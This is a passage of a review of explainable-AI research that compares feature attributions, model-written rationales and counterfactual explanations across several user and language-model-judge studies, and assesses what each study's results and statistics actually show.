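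When an explanation leaves out one of these, readers are likely to guess it. Suppose a heatmap marks "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" The model might be responding to the name of a country or to a type of food. A reader who guesses wrong will mispredict what happens if "Indian" or "fish" replaces the word. A model may also use the pronoun "she" only to work out which noun it refers to. An auditor who sees a high score for "she" could wrongly conclude that the model responds to gender, even though the score is correct.

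A written rationale can describe what a model represents internally without identifying what in the input caused that representation, which is the opposite of the gap in feature attribution. For example, if a model labels an animal a carnivore "because it has whiskers", the rationale doesn't show whether the model was responding to whiskers or to blades of grass that look like them.

Both papers rely on psychological research and constructed examples, and neither tests its predictions on readers. But Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues call an explanation successful if the reader's idea of the model is consistent with further examples of its behaviour, so researchers can test an explanation by asking readers to predict what the model will do next.

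### Attributions compared with written rationales

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a test of this kind with a language model in place of the reader. They tested explanations of the answers that three small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, they took a model's answer to the first question and an explanation of that answer. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the same model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Hong and Roth call the second question counterfactual, although it is a different question, not a small change to the first.

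The attributions came from MExGen, a method based on Shapley values that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Fixed templates turned the scores into text, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The models wrote the rationales, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

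| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Highlighting a whole sentence helped the judge a lot, while a single word such as "Arthur" gave the judge almost no information about the next answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when another language model rewrote the top-scoring evidence as a fluent sentence.

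But some of the gains have little to do with understanding the model. In the prompts in the paper's appendix, the judge gets the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or describes the passage also gives the judge facts it lacks. In one case, the judge read in the step-by-step reasoning that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The second question was when that office was founded, and the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

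Hong and Roth ran two checks that help measure this. A randomly chosen sentence improved the predictions for Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence, so the attribution picked out something useful. They also gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama, so most of what the judge learned from the reasoning was about the passage and the task. The result also doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful, since reasoning can help with prediction while leaving out what influenced the answer.

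A language-model judge can show that a text contains information a capable reader could use, but not that people would notice it, remember it or interpret it correctly. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for Llama, step-by-step reasoning still helped most, adding 17.9 points, while the top-scoring sentence added only 3.9. The two judges made the same prediction in only 29% of cases when given that sentence. Hong and Roth say it remains an open question how closely such results match human understanding.

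### Three outcomes that experiments measure

Experiments with people often report that an explanation improved "understanding" or "trust", but these words can refer to very different measurements.

| Outcome | What researchers measure | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | ratings of how clear or useful an explanation is | none directly, only whether readers feel they have an answer |
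| Prediction of the model | guesses of the model's output for an input | what the model responds to |
| Prediction of the model | attempts to change an input so that the output changes | what would have changed the output |
| Better decisions | accuracy on a real task with the model's help | whether to accept this output, which is one part of justification |

An explanation can improve one outcome without improving the others. A persuasive but false explanation may satisfy its readers, and someone who can predict a bad model's outputs perfectly may still rely on them too often.

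### Predicting what the model will do

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested both kinds of prediction with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. The participants saw descriptions of wines or mushrooms, each with six attributes that the researchers chose because lay people could understand them. The explanation was a list of weights, a decision tree or both. The weights described the model as a whole, but multiplying a weight by an attribute's value gives that attribute's contribution, much as in a feature attribution.

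Weights helped people most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had nonlinear effects. We would expect this if people can use an explanation only where its form suits the model. It may also help explain why some earlier studies favoured rules and others favoured LIME.

Participants were worse at changing the output than at predicting it. Earlier interviews with 24 students showed why. With the weights in front of them, some students worked out how far the total was from the threshold and divided by the weight of one attribute. Without the weights, they couldn't do this, and some just repeated an earlier change, which the main study's data suggest was the least effective strategy. People could follow a decision tree's rules on the screen but often failed to recall them. A language-model judge avoids both problems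 if the explanation is in its prompt.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heatmaps alone. Their 200 participants saw curves with highlighted regions and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then did 20 without. The researchers had generated the curves, so they knew which region determined the class and could set the highlighted region's overlap with it to exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Because the task was artificial, nobody could rely on expert knowledge.

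Participants' predictions were less accurate when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but were no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some of the accurate predictors described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. This fits the claim that readers fill in what an attribution leaves out, and it shows that a reader can predict well on a limited set of examples without having found the right rule.

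### Making better decisions

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 236 people recruited online estimated the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. They needed no knowledge of housing or AI. One group received no explanation, and another received SHAP scores. A third group saw a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the house for which the model would predict a price 50,000 lower. The fourth group saw ranges of such changes instead of a single one.

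When participants saw the model's price along with the explanation, only those given ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. The results for SHAP scores (*p* = 0.163) and single counterfactuals (*p* = 0.079) could be due to chance. No explanation significantly improved participants' later predictions of the model's price.

The group with ranges also chose more often to let the model estimate a price for them, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. When one group beats the control group and another narrowly fails to, that is weak evidence that the first group's explanation is better than the second's. The task also doesn't match what a counterfactual explains, because participants had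 to say what a house was worth and the explanation showed what would lower the model's price.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared more types of explanation on a task closer to the lender's. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to approve or reject eight loan applications. Six equal groups received no AI advice, advice alone, or advice with one of four explanations: similar examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Neither feature scores (*p* = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (*p* = 0.015) significantly improved accuracy at the study's strict threshold of 0.01.

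A later analysis, which Cau and Spano had not planned as a test, separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Counterfactuals now raised accuracy significantly, but less when the AI was right. If the analysis used wrong advice as its reference case, its coefficients mean that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. Helping people catch the AI's mistakes would be valuable, but this effect needs a new experiment designed to test it.

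### Satisfaction as a poor substitute

Participants in the loan study rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature scores. A company that chose explanations by these ratings would have rejected counterfactuals, even though their results for accuracy were more promising. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings matched their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with misleading heatmaps could not reliably tell how little they had learned.

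Readers' complaints can still show which question an explanation left unanswered. Ten participants who received feature scores told Cau and Spano that they wanted to know more about why the attributes had those weights. More or better scores of the same kind wouldn't explain the weights.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied experts' views on explanations under European data protection law. Participants called SHAP plots "somewhat useful" or "uninformative", and two thought the plots could mislead. The experts considered the plots partly suitable for contesting a decision, because a customer would at least know where to inquire further. They gave these opinions without observing anyone try to contest a decision.

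### Contrast, mechanism and justification

The experiments with people mostly cover what the model responds to and what would have changed its output. They less often cover contrastive questions, which ask why the model gave one output rather than another. Yin and Neubig's small study found a slight benefit from contrastive explanations, but its participants always knew the foil (the alternative output).

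None of these experiments tested whether readers can learn how a model computes its output. Baer and colleagues' question about the pattern concerned the input, not the steps inside the model. A direct test could use the lender's nested and two-route programs. Participants would see either input scores or a graph of the internal steps, then predict what each program does when a fault closes one route to approval. Only the graph could help, because the input scores are the same for both programs.

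These studies also did not test whether readers can judge if a decision is justified. The loan study rewarded participants for matching the true class of each application, but an accurate rejection can rest on forbidden grounds. Researchers could give people a mixture of lawful and unlawful decisions, with different explanations, and ask which ones they would contest and why. A lender that uses postcodes in place of religion would be a more useful test case than one that uses religion openly, which would be too easy to catch from an attribution.

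The participants should also include people whose own applications are at stake. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) asks whether such people can use SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations to answer questions that matter to them. It suggests that explanations tend to be informative where they vary little among similar cases. An applicant who has only her own scores can't tell how much the scores vary among cases like hers.
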